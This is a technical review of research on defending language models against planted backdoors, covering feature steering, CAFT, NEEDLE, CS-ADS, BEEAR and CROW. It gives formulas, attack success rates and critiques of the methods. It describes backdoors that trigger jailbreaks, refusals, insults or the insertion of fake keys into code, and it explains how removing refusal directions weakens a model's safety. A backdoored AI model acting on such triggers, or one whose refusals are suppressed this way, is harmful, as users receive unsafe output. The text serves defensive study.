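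The amplification results for sentiment are weaker evidence than they look. The task has only two labels, so any disturbance that makes the model favour the attacker's label will score well. For comparison, the researchers built a "defection probe", a direction computed from 50 yes/no questions such as "Are you being honest with me?". It has no obvious connection to film reviews, yet amplifying it produced the attacker's label on 100% of clean prompts for both sentiment backdoors. Suppressing it lowered triggered ASR by less than 4%.

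Mahmoud and colleagues also tried a direction that needs no SAE. They computed it from a single backdoor by subtracting the average hidden state on clean prompts from the average on triggered ones. Subtracting this direction lowered ASR by 80% for jailbreak, 77% for refusal, 62% for Watching and 39% for country, but had almost no effect on sentiment. For refusal, it did better than four of the five SAE features. The researchers conclude that SAE features give more precise control, but the comparison favours the SAE because it offers five features to choose from, rather than one direction. They report no test with randomly chosen features, which would have shown how much of the effect comes from disturbing the model in any way.

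### Detecting triggered prompts

The same features might help detect when a backdoor is active. Mahmoud and colleagues describe training a classifier to separate triggered from clean prompts, using the ten features that shifted most in the jailbreak model, then applying it unchanged to other backdoors. The clean prompts were the triggered ones with the trigger removed, so the classifier couldn't use a prompt's subject to tell them apart.

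The classifier's average AUROC ranged from 0.60 on Llama-3.1-8B to 0.81 on Gemma-3-12B. AUROC is the probability that a random triggered prompt gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The classifier did better than the detectors without an SAE on five of the six models, though only by 0.01 on Llama. The exception was Qwen3-32B, where a defection probe transferred from the jailbreak model scored 0.70 and the classifier scored 0.66.

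These averages somewhat overstate the classifiers' performance. They match the results for individual backdoors only if the better of two classifiers is used for each model. They also include jailbreak, which doesn't test transfer because it is the source backdoor, and the Qwen3-8B average omits BadEdit, where the AUROC was 0.52. On Llama, the better classifier had an AUROC below 0.5 on three of six backdoors, meaning it tended to rank clean prompts as more suspicious than triggered ones. It is also unclear how far the experiment tested transfer, because the appendix describes training the classifiers on features "from each backdoored model".

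Even a detector with an AUROC of 0.8 would be hard to use as an alarm. Suppose it caught 70% of triggered prompts and wrongly flagged 25% of clean ones. If one prompt in a thousand contained a trigger, the detector would raise more than 350 false alarms for every real one. It could still help an auditor compare two large batches of prompts.

### Blocking the shared directions during fine-tuning

CAFT uses the features to prevent a backdoor from forming. Casademunt and colleagues introduced it in 2025 to control what a model generalises from its fine-tuning data. During training, it removes the chosen SAE directions from the hidden states with the projection $h' = h - VV^{\top}h$, where the columns of $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span those directions.

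This affects learning as well as the current output. Training changes the weights according to the gradient, which measures how the loss would respond to a small change. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $h'$. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the original $h$ is

$$g - VV^{\top}g.$$

For any column $v$ of $V$, the component of this gradient along $v$ is $v^{\top}g - v^{\top}VV^{\top}g = v^{\top}g - v^{\top}g = 0$. Moving $h$ along a blocked direction can't reduce the loss, so training doesn't push the earlier layers to produce such a movement. After training, the model runs without the projection.

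The model can still learn the backdoor through directions that the projection does not remove, and training on the poisoned examples still rewards it for doing so. CAFT can therefore work only if the backdoor is harder to learn through those directions. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models on poisoned data with and without CAFT. The table shows triggered ASR in per cent for the cases they discuss individually.

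| Model and backdoor | Ordinary fine-tuning | CAFT | Used to find the features? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, jailbreak | 95.00 | 3.03 | Yes |
| Qwen3-8B, Watching | 100.00 | 0.00 | Yes |
| Qwen3-8B, country | 89.00 | 2.02 | No |
| Qwen3-8B, sentiment | 100.00 | 8.57 | No |
| Gemma-3-4B, country | 32.32 | 29.20 | No |

The country and sentiment results for Qwen3-8B matter most, because the defender's features came from other backdoors. The effects are large, but with only about 100 prompts per test, the differences between 0%, 2% and 3% mean little. Mahmoud and colleagues report similar drops in the other models, often from above 80% to near zero. The country backdoor in Gemma-3-4B is an odd exception, because the attack succeeded only a third of the time even without a defence.

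Refusal backdoors were harder to prevent than jailbreaking backdoors, whereas defences in BackdoorLLM did better against refusal. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that a refusal backdoor relies on the same mechanism as the model's ordinary refusals of harmful requests, so blocking one affects the other. Yet suppressing F25828 eliminated the refusal backdoor in the trained Qwen3-8B. Evidently, a method that removes a backdoor from a trained model won't necessarily stop training from producing the same behaviour another way.

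### Did the model still learn what it was supposed to?

A low ASR after CAFT could mean that the method blocked the backdoor or that the model learned less overall. For the Gemma models, Mahmoud and colleagues ran CAFT with a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$, a tenth of their standard value, because training was more stable at that rate. If ordinary fine-tuning kept the standard rate, slower learning may account for part of the difference in ASR between the two methods on those models.

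The best check would test whether the model had learned the clean part of its fine-tuning data. The researchers instead used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge that mostly measures what a model learned in pre-training. The scores below are percentages averaged over five backdoors.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | CAFT |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 67.38 | 69.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.33 | 64.04 |
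| Gemma-3-4B | 50.50 | 52.26 |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.33 | 25.87 |
| Qwen3-14B | 25.00 | 24.66 |

MMLU questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%. Both Qwen models tested score at that level with and without CAFT, so the results can't show that CAFT preserved their abilities. Either fine-tuning ruined the models or something went wrong with the test. The comparison also leaves out Qwen3-8B, the model with the most detailed attack results.

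The Gemma and Llama scores are more informative. Both Gemma models have higher average scores with CAFT, almost entirely because the Watching backdoor damaged them badly under ordinary fine-tuning (Gemma-3-4B scored 38%, against 53% with CAFT). Without that backdoor, the Gemma-3-12B averages are nearly equal, and Gemma-3-4B scores about 1.4 points lower with CAFT. There is reasonable evidence that CAFT does little harm to general knowledge in these three models, but no evidence about how well they learn a new task.

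### What the defender needs

RepGuard and CAFT both require control of the training run. RepGuard works directly on the possibly poisoned data and, according to its abstract, doesn't depend on a particular trigger pattern. It has to distinguish a backdoor from legitimate behaviour while the model is learning both.

CAFT doesn't require knowledge of the trigger or target in the new data either, but the defender must first have a clean copy of the model, several backdoored versions with known triggers, and an SAE trained for that model. Mahmoud and colleagues planted the backdoors with fairly little compute, using LoRA and usually a single pass through the data. The SAE is a bigger obstacle if nobody has published one. Features don't carry over from one base model to another. For example, F33881 comes from the 65,000-feature SAE for Qwen3-8B, while the SAE for Qwen3-14B has only about 16,000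 features. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the procedure works across model families, but the defender has to repeat it for each model.

The known backdoors also have to resemble the unknown one. Mahmoud and colleagues looked for an exception by reproducing an inductive backdoor, in which a model generalises an association beyond what is explicit in its training data. Their training examples linked the year 2027 to Israeli content and earlier years to food from other countries. Qwen3-8B then favoured Israel in answers to unrelated questions dated 2027. The five shared features neither responded strongly to this backdoor nor reliably suppressed it. Only two features controlled it consistently, and both were specific to Hebrew text and Israel-related content. Blocking the shared features during training would probably not have prevented this backdoor.

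An attacker who knows which features a defender blocks could try to avoid them, and Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test this. Avoiding them should be harder for an attacker who can only poison a dataset than for one who controls the whole training run, because the victim's training determines which features the model uses. But the inductive backdoor suggests that well-chosen data may be enough.

Neither RepGuard nor CAFT cleans a finished checkpoint by itself. If a company starts from a model that already has a backdoor, either method may limit what further fine-tuning adds, but these experiments don't show that either would remove the existing backdoor. BadEdit alters the weights directly, so the defender has no training run in which to intervene. Steering can act on a finished model, but Mahmoud and colleagues regard it mainly as a way to test causes and don't consider it ready for deployment.

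## Can a backdoor be removed from a trained model without retraining it?

RepGuard and CAFT are applied during training, so someone who has only downloaded a finished checkpoint can't use them. If the backdoor has its own direction in the hidden states, that person may still be able to intervene on that direction. Steering does this each time the model runs. Weight orthogonalisation changes the weights once, so that the model no longer produces anything along the direction.

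Researchers have tried both steering and weight editing on image models. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalcin, Krcek and colleagues (2026) steered models by adding a backdoor direction to the hidden states of clean images and subtracting it from those of triggered ones. Adding the direction strengthened the backdoor to some degree and subtracting it weakened the backdoor to some degree, but they didn't find steering particularly effective. They note that steering is often very sensitive to its settings, which they chose not to tune. For language models, CS-ADS (2026) uses steering and NEEDLE (2026) edits the weights.

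### CS-ADS: steering without a clean model

Mahmoud and colleagues computed a steering vector by contrasting triggered prompts with clean ones, which requires knowing the trigger. Other defences get their contrast from a second model or a safety dataset. *Activation Decomposition and Steering for LLM Backdoor Remediation* (Zhong, Xu and Naseem, 2026) proposes a method that needs neither, called Contrastive-Selective Activation Decomposition and Steering.

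The method relies on pairs of prompts that carry the same harmless meaning in different proportions, even when the backdoor affects both prompts similarly. The paper's abstract gives no formula, but a simple sum shows why such pairs could help. Let $m$ be the shared meaning and $b$ the backdoor part, which is equally strong in both hidden states:

$$h_1 = \alpha_1 m + b, \qquad h_2 = \alpha_2 m + b, \qquad h_1 - h_2 = (\alpha_1 - \alpha_2)\,m.$$

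Subtracting one hidden state from the other cancels the backdoor part. Suppose that $m = (2, 1, 0)$, $b = (0, 0, 5)$, and the second prompt carries half as much of the meaning. The hidden states are then $h_1 = (2, 1, 5)$ and $h_2 = (1, 0.5, 5)$, and their difference is $(1, 0.5, 0)$, which points along $m$. The defender has found the direction of the ordinary meaning without seeing a clean prompt, and can steer towards it. Removing that direction from $h_1$ leaves the backdoor part, $(0, 0, 5)$.

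This works only if the backdoor is about equally strong in both prompts. If it is stronger in the prompt that carries more of the meaning, the difference also contains some of the backdoor, and steering along that difference could make the attack more likely to succeed.

CS-ADS applies its vectors during generation. Zhong and colleagues report that it defends effectively against several recent attacks, with "feasible" quality that is better than that of steering vectors computed from a dataset. The abstract omits the names of the attacks and models, the attack success rates and the clean utility, so it isn't enough for a numerical comparison with other defences.

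Researchers disagree about whether CS-ADS needs a clean reference model. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, cite it as a method that uses one, whereas Zhong and colleagues say that it needs no auxiliary model. Kim and colleagues didn't test CS-ADS.

### NEEDLE: finding the backdoor direction

Kim and colleagues propose NEEDLE in that preprint, which is still under peer review. They tested it on two 4-billion-parameter models, Gemma-3-4B-IT and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, and planted three kinds of backdoor in each by LoRA fine-tuning. The first makes the model answer every triggered prompt with "You are stupid!". The second is a targeted-refusal backdoor. The third makes the model insert a fake API key into code, but only when the prompt contains the trigger and asks for code. They used two triggers for each kind, "BadMagic" from BadNets and a "Current year"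 trigger like Sleeper's, for a total of six attacks per model.

To find the backdoor direction, NEEDLE takes 100 harmless prompts, makes a triggered copy of each, and lets the model answer them all. At each layer, it averages the hidden states over the tokens of the responses. This gives a mean $\mu_t$ for triggered prompts and a mean $\mu_o$ for ordinary ones. The direction is

$$\tilde{b} = \delta - \frac{\mu_o^{\top}\delta}{\lVert\mu_o\rVert^2}\,\mu_o, \qquad \delta = \mu_t - \mu_o,$$

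scaled to length 1. The subtraction makes the direction orthogonal to the average ordinary state, which should limit the damage to ordinary text when NEEDLE removes it.

Removing the direction worked best when it was computed from the average over the whole response. Kim and colleagues also tested directions from other positions on models with the insult backdoor. In Gemma, triggered ASR was 100% after removing a direction from the last token of the prompt, 78.5% with one from the first token of the response, and 5.5% with the average over all response tokens. Qwen was less sensitive to position, with corresponding rates of 9%, 26.5% and 2.5%. A defender who examined only the end of the prompt could therefore wrongly conclude that Gemma's backdoor has no removable direction.

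Targeted refusal required a different calculation because a triggered response is a refusal and an ordinary one is not, so the contrast between them mostly measures refusal in general. The researchers instead generated one ordinary answer per prompt and ran the model over it twice, once after the clean prompt and once after the triggered prompt. The two runs then differ only because of the trigger, but the resulting signal is two to four orders of magnitude weaker than the one from the insult backdoor.

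To check what the directions represent, Kim and colleagues converted them into the words they make more likely. The insult direction gave "stupid" and "idiots", and the code direction gave "KEY" and "PRIVATE". Random directions gave unrelated words.

### Editing the weights

A layer's attention heads and its MLP each produce what they add to the hidden state by multiplying some internal vector $z$ by an output matrix $W$. The simplest way to stop a layer from writing along $b$ is

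$$W' = W - b\,b^{\top}W.$$

Because $b$ has length 1, $b^{\top}W' = 0$, so the matrix's output has no component along $b$ for any value of $z$. This has the same effect as projecting each layer's contribution before adding it to the hidden state, but adds no computation during generation. Arditi and colleagues introduced the technique in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) and used it to suppress a model's ability to refuse.

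The edit doesn't erase what earlier layers have written along $b$. NEEDLE changes only layers 12 to 34, because the backdoor signal becomes strong around the middle of the model. When Kim and colleagues edited all 34 layers of Gemma, the triggered ASR of one insult backdoor was 0% instead of 3%, but the loss in benchmark performance grew from 0.2% to 4%.

### Why plain removal weakens refusals

Plain removal also made the models with the BadNets insult backdoor worse at refusing in general. The share of 749 harmful prompts without a trigger that received a harmful response rose by 14 percentage points in Gemma and 13 in Qwen.

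The likely reason is that the backdoor direction overlaps with directions the model uses to refuse. Kim and colleagues estimated these refusal directions from 100 pairs of responses to harmful prompts, each with one refusal and one compliant answer. They took the average difference within the pairs as the main refusal direction, then found three more using singular value decomposition, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The four directions span what they call the refusal subspace.

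Removing all four directions from the hidden states at a middle layer lowered the refusal rate on harmful prompts from 95% to 18% in Gemma, and from 96% to 44% in Qwen. Random changes of the same size lowered it to between 56% and 81%. Removing only the three additional directions had a larger effect than removing only the main one, so protecting the main direction alone would leave much of the refusal behaviour unprotected.

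The table shows the cosine similarity between the backdoor direction and the refusal subspace, averaged over the edited layers. A score of 0 means no overlap, and 1 means that the backdoor direction lies entirely inside the subspace. A random direction in a space this large would usually score below 0.1.

| Backdoor | Gemma, main direction | Gemma, all four | Qwen, main direction | Qwen, all four |
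|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Targeted refusal | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Code injection | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.17 |

Kim and colleagues describe the backdoor direction as highly correlated with refusal. That is fair for targeted refusal, where the attacker's output is itself a refusal, but the overlap is small for code injection. They report how much plain removal reduces safety only for insult backdoors, so the paper doesn't show whether removing a code-injection backdoor requires the protection.

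Side effects of this kind also occur outside backdoor removal. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, found a trade-off between controlling a model by steering and keeping it safe. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible*, an ICML paper, describes a way to find a single direction whose removal from a steering vector restores most of the lost safety. NEEDLE addresses the problem differently, by specifying what the edit must leave unchanged.

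### Protecting the refusal subspace

Let the columns of $R$ be the four refusal directions, perpendicular and of length 1. NEEDLE first computes the part of $b$ that lies outside the refusal subspace, then makes the whole correction along that part:

$$u = (I - RR^{\top})\,b, \qquad W^{(1)} = W - \frac{u\,(b^{\top}W)}{\lVert u\rVert^2}.$$

Since $b^{\top}u = \lVert u\rVert^2$, the new matrix still satisfies $b^{\top}W^{(1)} = 0$. Since $R^{\top}u = 0$, it also satisfies $R^{\top}W^{(1)} = R^{\top}W$, so the layer writes exactly as much along each refusal direction as before.

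For example, let the first of three coordinates be refusal, and let $b = (0.6, 0, 0.8)$. Suppose a layer writes $(1, 0, 2)$, which has a component of 2.2 along $b$. Plain removal subtracts $2.2\,b$ and leaves $(-0.32, 0, 0.24)$, which reverses the refusal signal from 1 to $-0.32$. NEEDLE changes only the third coordinate and leaves $(1, 0, -0.75)$. The refusal signal is still 1, and the component along $b$ is $0.6 - 0.6 = 0$.

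Protecting the refusal subspace makes the edit larger. If the overlap is $c$, NEEDLE's change is $1/\sqrt{1 - c^2}$ times the size of the plain one, or 1.25 times in this example and about twice for an overlap of 0.86. If $b$ lay entirely inside the refusal subspace, $u$ would be zero and the formula would have no solution. NEEDLE also leaves the part of the backdoor inside the subspace in place and adds a contribution outside it to cancel that part along $b$, so later layers may still respond to what remains.

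A second step deals with a complication. Editing one layer changes the input to the next, so the refusal signal can drift even though each matrix satisfies both equations. NEEDLE therefore edits the layers in order. After each edit, it measures how far the refusal components have moved and fits a small linear correction to the MLP's output matrix. The correction itself writes nothing along $b$. (Gemma normalises the MLP's output before adding it to the hidden state, so the equations hold only approximately there.)

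Kim and colleagues tested each step on Gemma with the BadNets insult backdoor. The values are percentages, except in the last column, which gives the increase in the harmful-response rate in percentage points.

| Version | Triggered ASR | Increase in harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| Plain removal | 5.5 | 14.0 |
| Main refusal direction protected | 2.0 | 11.6 |
| Four directions protected, no correction | 2.0 | 6.7 |
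| Full NEEDLE | 3.0 | 5.8 |

Protecting four directions accounts for most of the improvement. The layer-by-layer correction lowers the harmful-response rate by another 0.9 percentage points, which is six or seven of the 749 prompts, so this test is weak evidence that the correction helps.

### Results on six attacks

The fairest comparison for NEEDLE is with overwrite fine-tuning (OSFT), because both require the trigger. OSFT inserts the trigger into 100 ordinary prompts and trains the model to give the normal answers. In the next table, "benchmark loss" is NEEDLE's average relative loss on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following, where a negative value is a gain. "Harmful responses" is the change in percentage points after NEEDLE.

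| Model, backdoor and trigger | ASR before | ASR, NEEDLE | ASR, OSFT | Benchmark loss | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, insult, BadNets | 100.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.21 | +5.83 |
| Gemma, insult, Sleeper | 100.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.15 | +3.03 |
| Gemma, refusal, BadNets | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 1.62 | +9.08 |
| Gemma, refusal, Sleeper | 100.0 | 6.5 | 0.5 | −0.69 | +4.27 |
| Gemma, code, BadNets | 98.5 | 0.0 | 84.0 | 0.15 | +0.93 |
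| Gemma, code, Sleeper | 98.5 | 0.0 | 91.5 | 0.46 | +0.53 |
| Qwen, insult, BadNets | 100.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.57 | +3.96 |
| Qwen, insult, Sleeper | 100.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | −0.97 | −28.52 |
| Qwen, refusal, BadNets | 97.5 | 11.5 | 0.5 | 0.07 | +2.54 |
| Qwen, refusal, Sleeper | 99.0 | 15.5 | 0.5 | 1.46 | +1.74 |
| Qwen, code, BadNets | 99.0 | 0.0 | 85.5 | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Qwen, code, Sleeper | 99.0 | 0.0 | 90.0 | 1.27 | −2.00 |

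NEEDLE lowered triggered ASR to an average of 1.7% in Gemma and 5% in Qwen. The three other defences in the paper, which don't use the trigger, averaged between 28% and 69%, apart from CROW, which reached 5% on Gemma but reduced the model's benchmark performance by 15%.

NEEDLE's lead over OSFT comes entirely from code injection. OSFT has the lower ASR in seven of the other eight rows. It may have failed on code because the researchers trained it on general instructions from the Alpaca dataset, while they computed NEEDLE's direction from coding prompts. The code backdoor was already inactive on triggered prompts that didn't ask for code, so most of the OSFT examples gave the model nothing to unlearn. Running OSFT on triggered coding prompts would show whether NEEDLE really has an advantage on code.

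The stronger argument for NEEDLE is that it changes the model less than OSFT does. Kim and colleagues measured the change by KL divergence, which is zero when two models give the same next-token probabilities and grows as those probabilities differ more. On clean prompts, the average divergence from the backdoored model was 0.03 in Gemma and 0.11 in Qwen after NEEDLE, compared with 0.50 and 0.55 after OSFT. NEEDLE also reduced safety less for the targeted-refusal backdoors, raising the harmful-response rate by 2 to 9 points, compared with 12 to 19 for OSFT.

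Benchmark scores fell by an average of only 0.5% in Gemma and 0.7% in Qwen, although OSFT slightly improved both models. The largest drop on a single test was in instruction following, where Qwen with the Sleeper version of the code backdoor fell from 74.1% to 69.7%.

The average safety figure for Qwen is misleading because one attack accounts for the whole improvement. Harmful responses fall by an average of 3.7 points across the six attacks, but they fall by 28.5 points for the Sleeper insult backdoor and rise by an average of 1.2 points for the other five.

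These changes are also relative to the poisoned models, and the paper gives no harmful-response rate for the original models. Some of the poisoned models were already unsafe. Gemma with the Sleeper insult backdoor gave harmful responses to 64% of the harmful prompts before NEEDLE and 67% afterwards. An edit designed to preserve a poisoned model's behaviour also keeps any damage that poisoning did to its ordinary refusals.

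Kim and colleagues repeated the BadNets insult test in three other settings. Triggered ASR fell from 100% to 0.5% in the larger Gemma-3-12B-IT, and to 5% in Gemma and 2% in Qwen when the attack used full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights instead of adding a LoRA correction. This suggests that the single direction isn't just a by-product of LoRA. They didn't test jailbreak backdoors, which may be the hardest case for this method because the trigger acts on refusal itself.

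### Does a low ASR mean that the answers are normal again?

NEEDLE is intended to make the model answer a triggered prompt as it would without the trigger, but the ASR only measures whether the answer contains certain words. For refusals, these include "sorry", "as an AI" and "will not". The list would catch "We are sorry", a kind of rewording that *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor* found exact matching missed, but not "I can't help with that". For insults, a switch from "stupid" to "idiot" would count as a success for the defence.

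Kim and colleagues show that, after the edit, the hidden states of triggered and clean prompts are close together along the backdoor direction. But NEEDLE's edit is designed to remove that direction, so similarity along it is weak evidence about the rest of the hidden state. A direct test would compare the answers to the same prompts with and without the trigger, or have a judge rate their quality. Kim and colleagues measure how far triggered answers move from the backdoored ones, but not how close they come to normal ones.

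### What the defender needs, and what an attacker could do

NEEDLE requires the model's weights, the trigger, and the rule for inserting it into a prompt. It also requires harmful prompts that the model refuses, others that it answers, and a classifier to tell the two apart. It doesn't require a clean copy of the model or any of the poisoned training data. For a backdoor active only in some contexts, as in code injection, the defender must also know the context, or the triggered prompts won't produce the behaviour.

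NEEDLE needs the trigger, which the user of an unknown checkpoint rarely has. Kim and colleagues therefore present it as the second stage of a defence, after a tool such as the one in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) has recovered the trigger from the model. However, they gave NEEDLE the exact trigger in every test. A recovered trigger may be incomplete or slightly wrong, and nobody has measured how much that would weaken the edit. CS-ADS would suit a user without the trigger better if it works as its abstract describes.

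Kim and colleagues say they didn't test attacks designed to evade removal from the hidden states. The CS-ADS abstract mentions only existing attacks. Judging from its mathematics, NEEDLE's likely weak points are that it removes one direction per layer and can do little when that direction lies mostly inside the refusal subspace. Kim and colleagues also leave open whether an edited model can relearn the backdoor during later fine-tuning.

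## Can further training remove a backdoor whose trigger is unknown?

NEEDLE and OSFT need the trigger, which most people who download a checkpoint don't have. These users can still fine-tune the model on clean examples, but the backdoor often survives. *CROW* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned poisoned copies of Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 clean examples. The average triggered ASR of five refusal backdoors fell only from 84% to 66%, and the ASR for BadNets rose from 94.5% to 98.5%. This is probably because clean prompts hardly activate the link between trigger and target, so training on them barely changes the weights that store it.

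A defender who doesn't know the trigger therefore needs a substitute for it. BEEAR and CROW imitate a trigger by disturbing the model's internal vectors. Li and Kim's method and Locphylax plant new backdoors with triggers that the defender knows. Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning (TICU), the latest of the five methods, needs the real trigger or a reconstruction of it.

### BEEAR: searching for the shift that a trigger causes

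*BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) examined six models with backdoors that produce harmful answers or insecure code. At layer 9 of 32, each model's trigger moved the hidden states of different prompts in roughly the same direction. In the earlier notation, $h_{\text{bd}}$ is about the same vector for every prompt. A defender can then search for that vector instead of the trigger's words. This is easier because vectors, unlike words, can change gradually, so the search can use gradients.

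BEEAR adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the hidden states of the last five tokens at layer 9. Let $F_\theta(x,\delta)$ be the model's output with this perturbation, and let $\mathcal{L}$ be the usual training loss, which is low when the model gives a listed answer high probability. For $N$ harmful prompts $x_i$, each with an unwanted answer $u_i$ and a safe answer $s_i$, BEEAR first looks for the perturbation that best produces the unwanted answers:

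$$\delta^* = \arg\min_\delta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\mathcal{L}(F_\theta(x_i,\delta),u_i) - \mathcal{L}(F_\theta(x_i,\delta),s_i)\right].$$

The same $\delta$ has to work for all the prompts. BEEAR then holds it fixed and trains the weights to give the safe answers anyway, together with normal answers $q_j$ to $M$ ordinary prompts $p_j$:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}(F_\theta(x_i,\delta^*),s_i) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathcal{L}(F_\theta(p_j),q_j).$$

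The two steps alternate, because a perturbation that worked on the old weights may not work on the new ones.

The researchers used 400 harmful requests to defend against jailbreak backdoors. The safe answers were the model's own refusals without the trigger, and the unwanted answer was the single word "Sure". They took another 300 examples from ordinary conversations. In the table, triggered ASR for jailbreaks is the percentage of 120 new harmful requests for which GPT-4 gave the model's answer its highest harm rating. MT-Bench is a set of open-ended questions whose answers another language model rates out of 10.

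| Backdoor | ASR before | ASR after | MT-Bench after (change) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak, 12-token trigger at the end | 83.33 | 4.17 | 5.18 (+0.49) |
| Jailbreak, 2-token trigger at the end | 75.83 | 5.83 | 5.11 (+0.22) |
| Jailbreak, 12-token trigger at the start | 76.67 | 7.50 | 4.95 (+0.28) |
| Jailbreak, 2-token trigger at the start | 80.00 | 5.00 | 4.23 (+0.61) |
| Jailbreak, long passage at both ends | 81.67 | 0.00 | 5.65 (+0.01) |
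| Jailbreak from poisoned human feedback, model 1 | 95.00 | 0.83 | 4.10 (+1.14) |
| Jailbreak from poisoned human feedback, model 2 | 91.67 | 0.83 | 4.17 (+0.25) |
| Insecure code | 8 of 17 | 0 of 17 | 4.40 (+0.07) |

BEEAR works about equally well for triggers at the start and the end of the prompt, whereas searching for trigger words works much better when the search covers the trigger's actual position. When Zeng, Sun and colleagues searched for a 12-token string at the end of the prompt and trained against it, the attack success rate fell to 3% when the real trigger was also at the end, but only to 72% when it was at the start. The search took more than 20 hours on eight H100 processors, while BEEAR took about six minutes.

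Poisoning had already damaged the models, so the gains in MT-Bench are less impressive than they look. The unpoisoned Llama-2-7B-Chat scores 6.37, and the five defended models built on it score between 4.23 and 5.65. The researchers also used MT-Bench scores to decide when to stop training, so the benchmark isn't an independent test of utility.

BEEAR may not find the backdoor itself. Its perturbation only has to make the model start its answer with "Sure", and any vector that switches off refusal would do that. Arditi and colleagues showed that unpoisoned models have such vectors too. BEEAR may therefore make refusals harder to switch off in general, which would be enough against a jailbreak backdoor but not against one whose target behaviour is unrelated to refusal.

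The defender must also have a good idea of what the attacker wants. Zeng, Sun and colleagues say that BEEAR may do little if, for example, the defender trains against jailbreaks while the attacker wants the model to produce particular web addresses. In the insecure-code test, the unwanted answers were 1,000 unused examples from the attacker's own dataset, which a real defender wouldn't have. That test also had only 17 tasks, and zero failures in 17 is compatible with a true failure rate of almost 20%.

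### CROW: penalising abrupt changes between layers

CROW, which Min and colleagues presented at ICML in 2025, relies on how a token's hidden state changes from one layer to the next, and doesn't need a list of unwanted answers. These changes are smooth in a clean model, but Min and colleagues found larger jumps in a backdoored model when the trigger was present, mainly in the early and middle layers.

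Let $H_t^{(l)}$ be the hidden state of token $t$ after layer $l$, in a text of $T$ tokens and a model of $N$ layers. CROW's consistency loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{l=2}^{N}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(1-\cos\left(H_t^{(l)},H_t^{(l-1)}\right)\right).$$

The cosine is 1 when two successive hidden states point the same way, so the loss is zero if no layer changes any direction. A clean prompt gives little to correct, so CROW first makes the loss worse. It moves every number in the initial token vectors $H^{(0)}$ by a small amount $\epsilon$, in whichever direction increases the loss:

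$$H_{\text{adv}}^{(0)} = H^{(0)} + \epsilon\,\text{sign}\left(\nabla_{H^{(0)}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}}\right).$$

It then runs the model on the disturbed vectors, computes the consistency loss again, and trains the weights to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}}^{\text{adv}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary next-token loss on clean text. Min and colleagues used 100 clean examples, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and LoRA fine-tuning, which took less than four minutes on one A100 processor.

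If every layer can stretch the gap between two hidden states by a factor of $\zeta$, then $L$ layers can stretch it by $\zeta^L$, which is a factor of 21 when $\zeta = 1.1$ and $L = 32$. Min and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that keeping successive hidden states close together holds $\zeta$ near 1, so a trigger's effect can't grow.

This doesn't quite follow. The function $x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ never differs from $x$ by more than 0.01, but its slope reaches 11. A weaker bound does hold, since a layer that moves every hidden state by at most $\tau$ can increase the gap between two of them by at most $2\tau$. But this bound applies only if the movements are also small on triggered prompts, and CROW trains only on slightly disturbed clean prompts. A trigger adds whole words, so only experiments can show whether the smoothness carries over to triggered prompts.

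The next table gives Min and colleagues' results, averaged over the five BackdoorLLM attacks. For code injection, they used only BadNets. They call the insult backdoor "sentiment steering". Each cell gives the triggered ASR in per cent, then the MT-Bench score.

| Model and backdoor | No defence | Clean fine-tuning | CROW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, insult | 33.15 / 2.51 | 10.17 / 5.27 | 0.52 / 3.77 |
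| Llama-2-13B, insult | 57.23 / 2.65 | 30.31 / 5.48 | 2.08 / 4.59 |
| Mistral-7B, insult | 53.33 / 3.41 | 42.51 / 5.30 | 1.81 / 3.93 |
| Llama-2-7B, refusal | 84.09 / 4.39 | 66.41 / 4.61 | 4.72 / 4.19 |
| Llama-2-13B, refusal | 90.12 / 4.99 | 62.97 / 4.79 | 7.00 / 4.56 |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | 85.28 / 5.18 | 78.36 / 5.11 | 1.72 / 4.54 |
| CodeLlama-7B, code injection | 63.41 / 3.00 | 3.07 / 4.76 | 0.87 / 3.95 |
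| CodeLlama-13B, code injection | 72.97 / 3.18 | 9.92 / 4.83 | 2.99 / 4.53 |

CROW lowers ASR far more than clean fine-tuning does for the insult and refusal backdoors, but clean fine-tuning alone removes most of the code injection backdoor. CROW's MT-Bench scores are 0.2 to 1.5 points lower than those of clean fine-tuning in every row. Min and colleagues emphasise that CROW often scores higher than the undefended model, but for insults and code injection that gain comes from the clean data, and the consistency loss reduces it.

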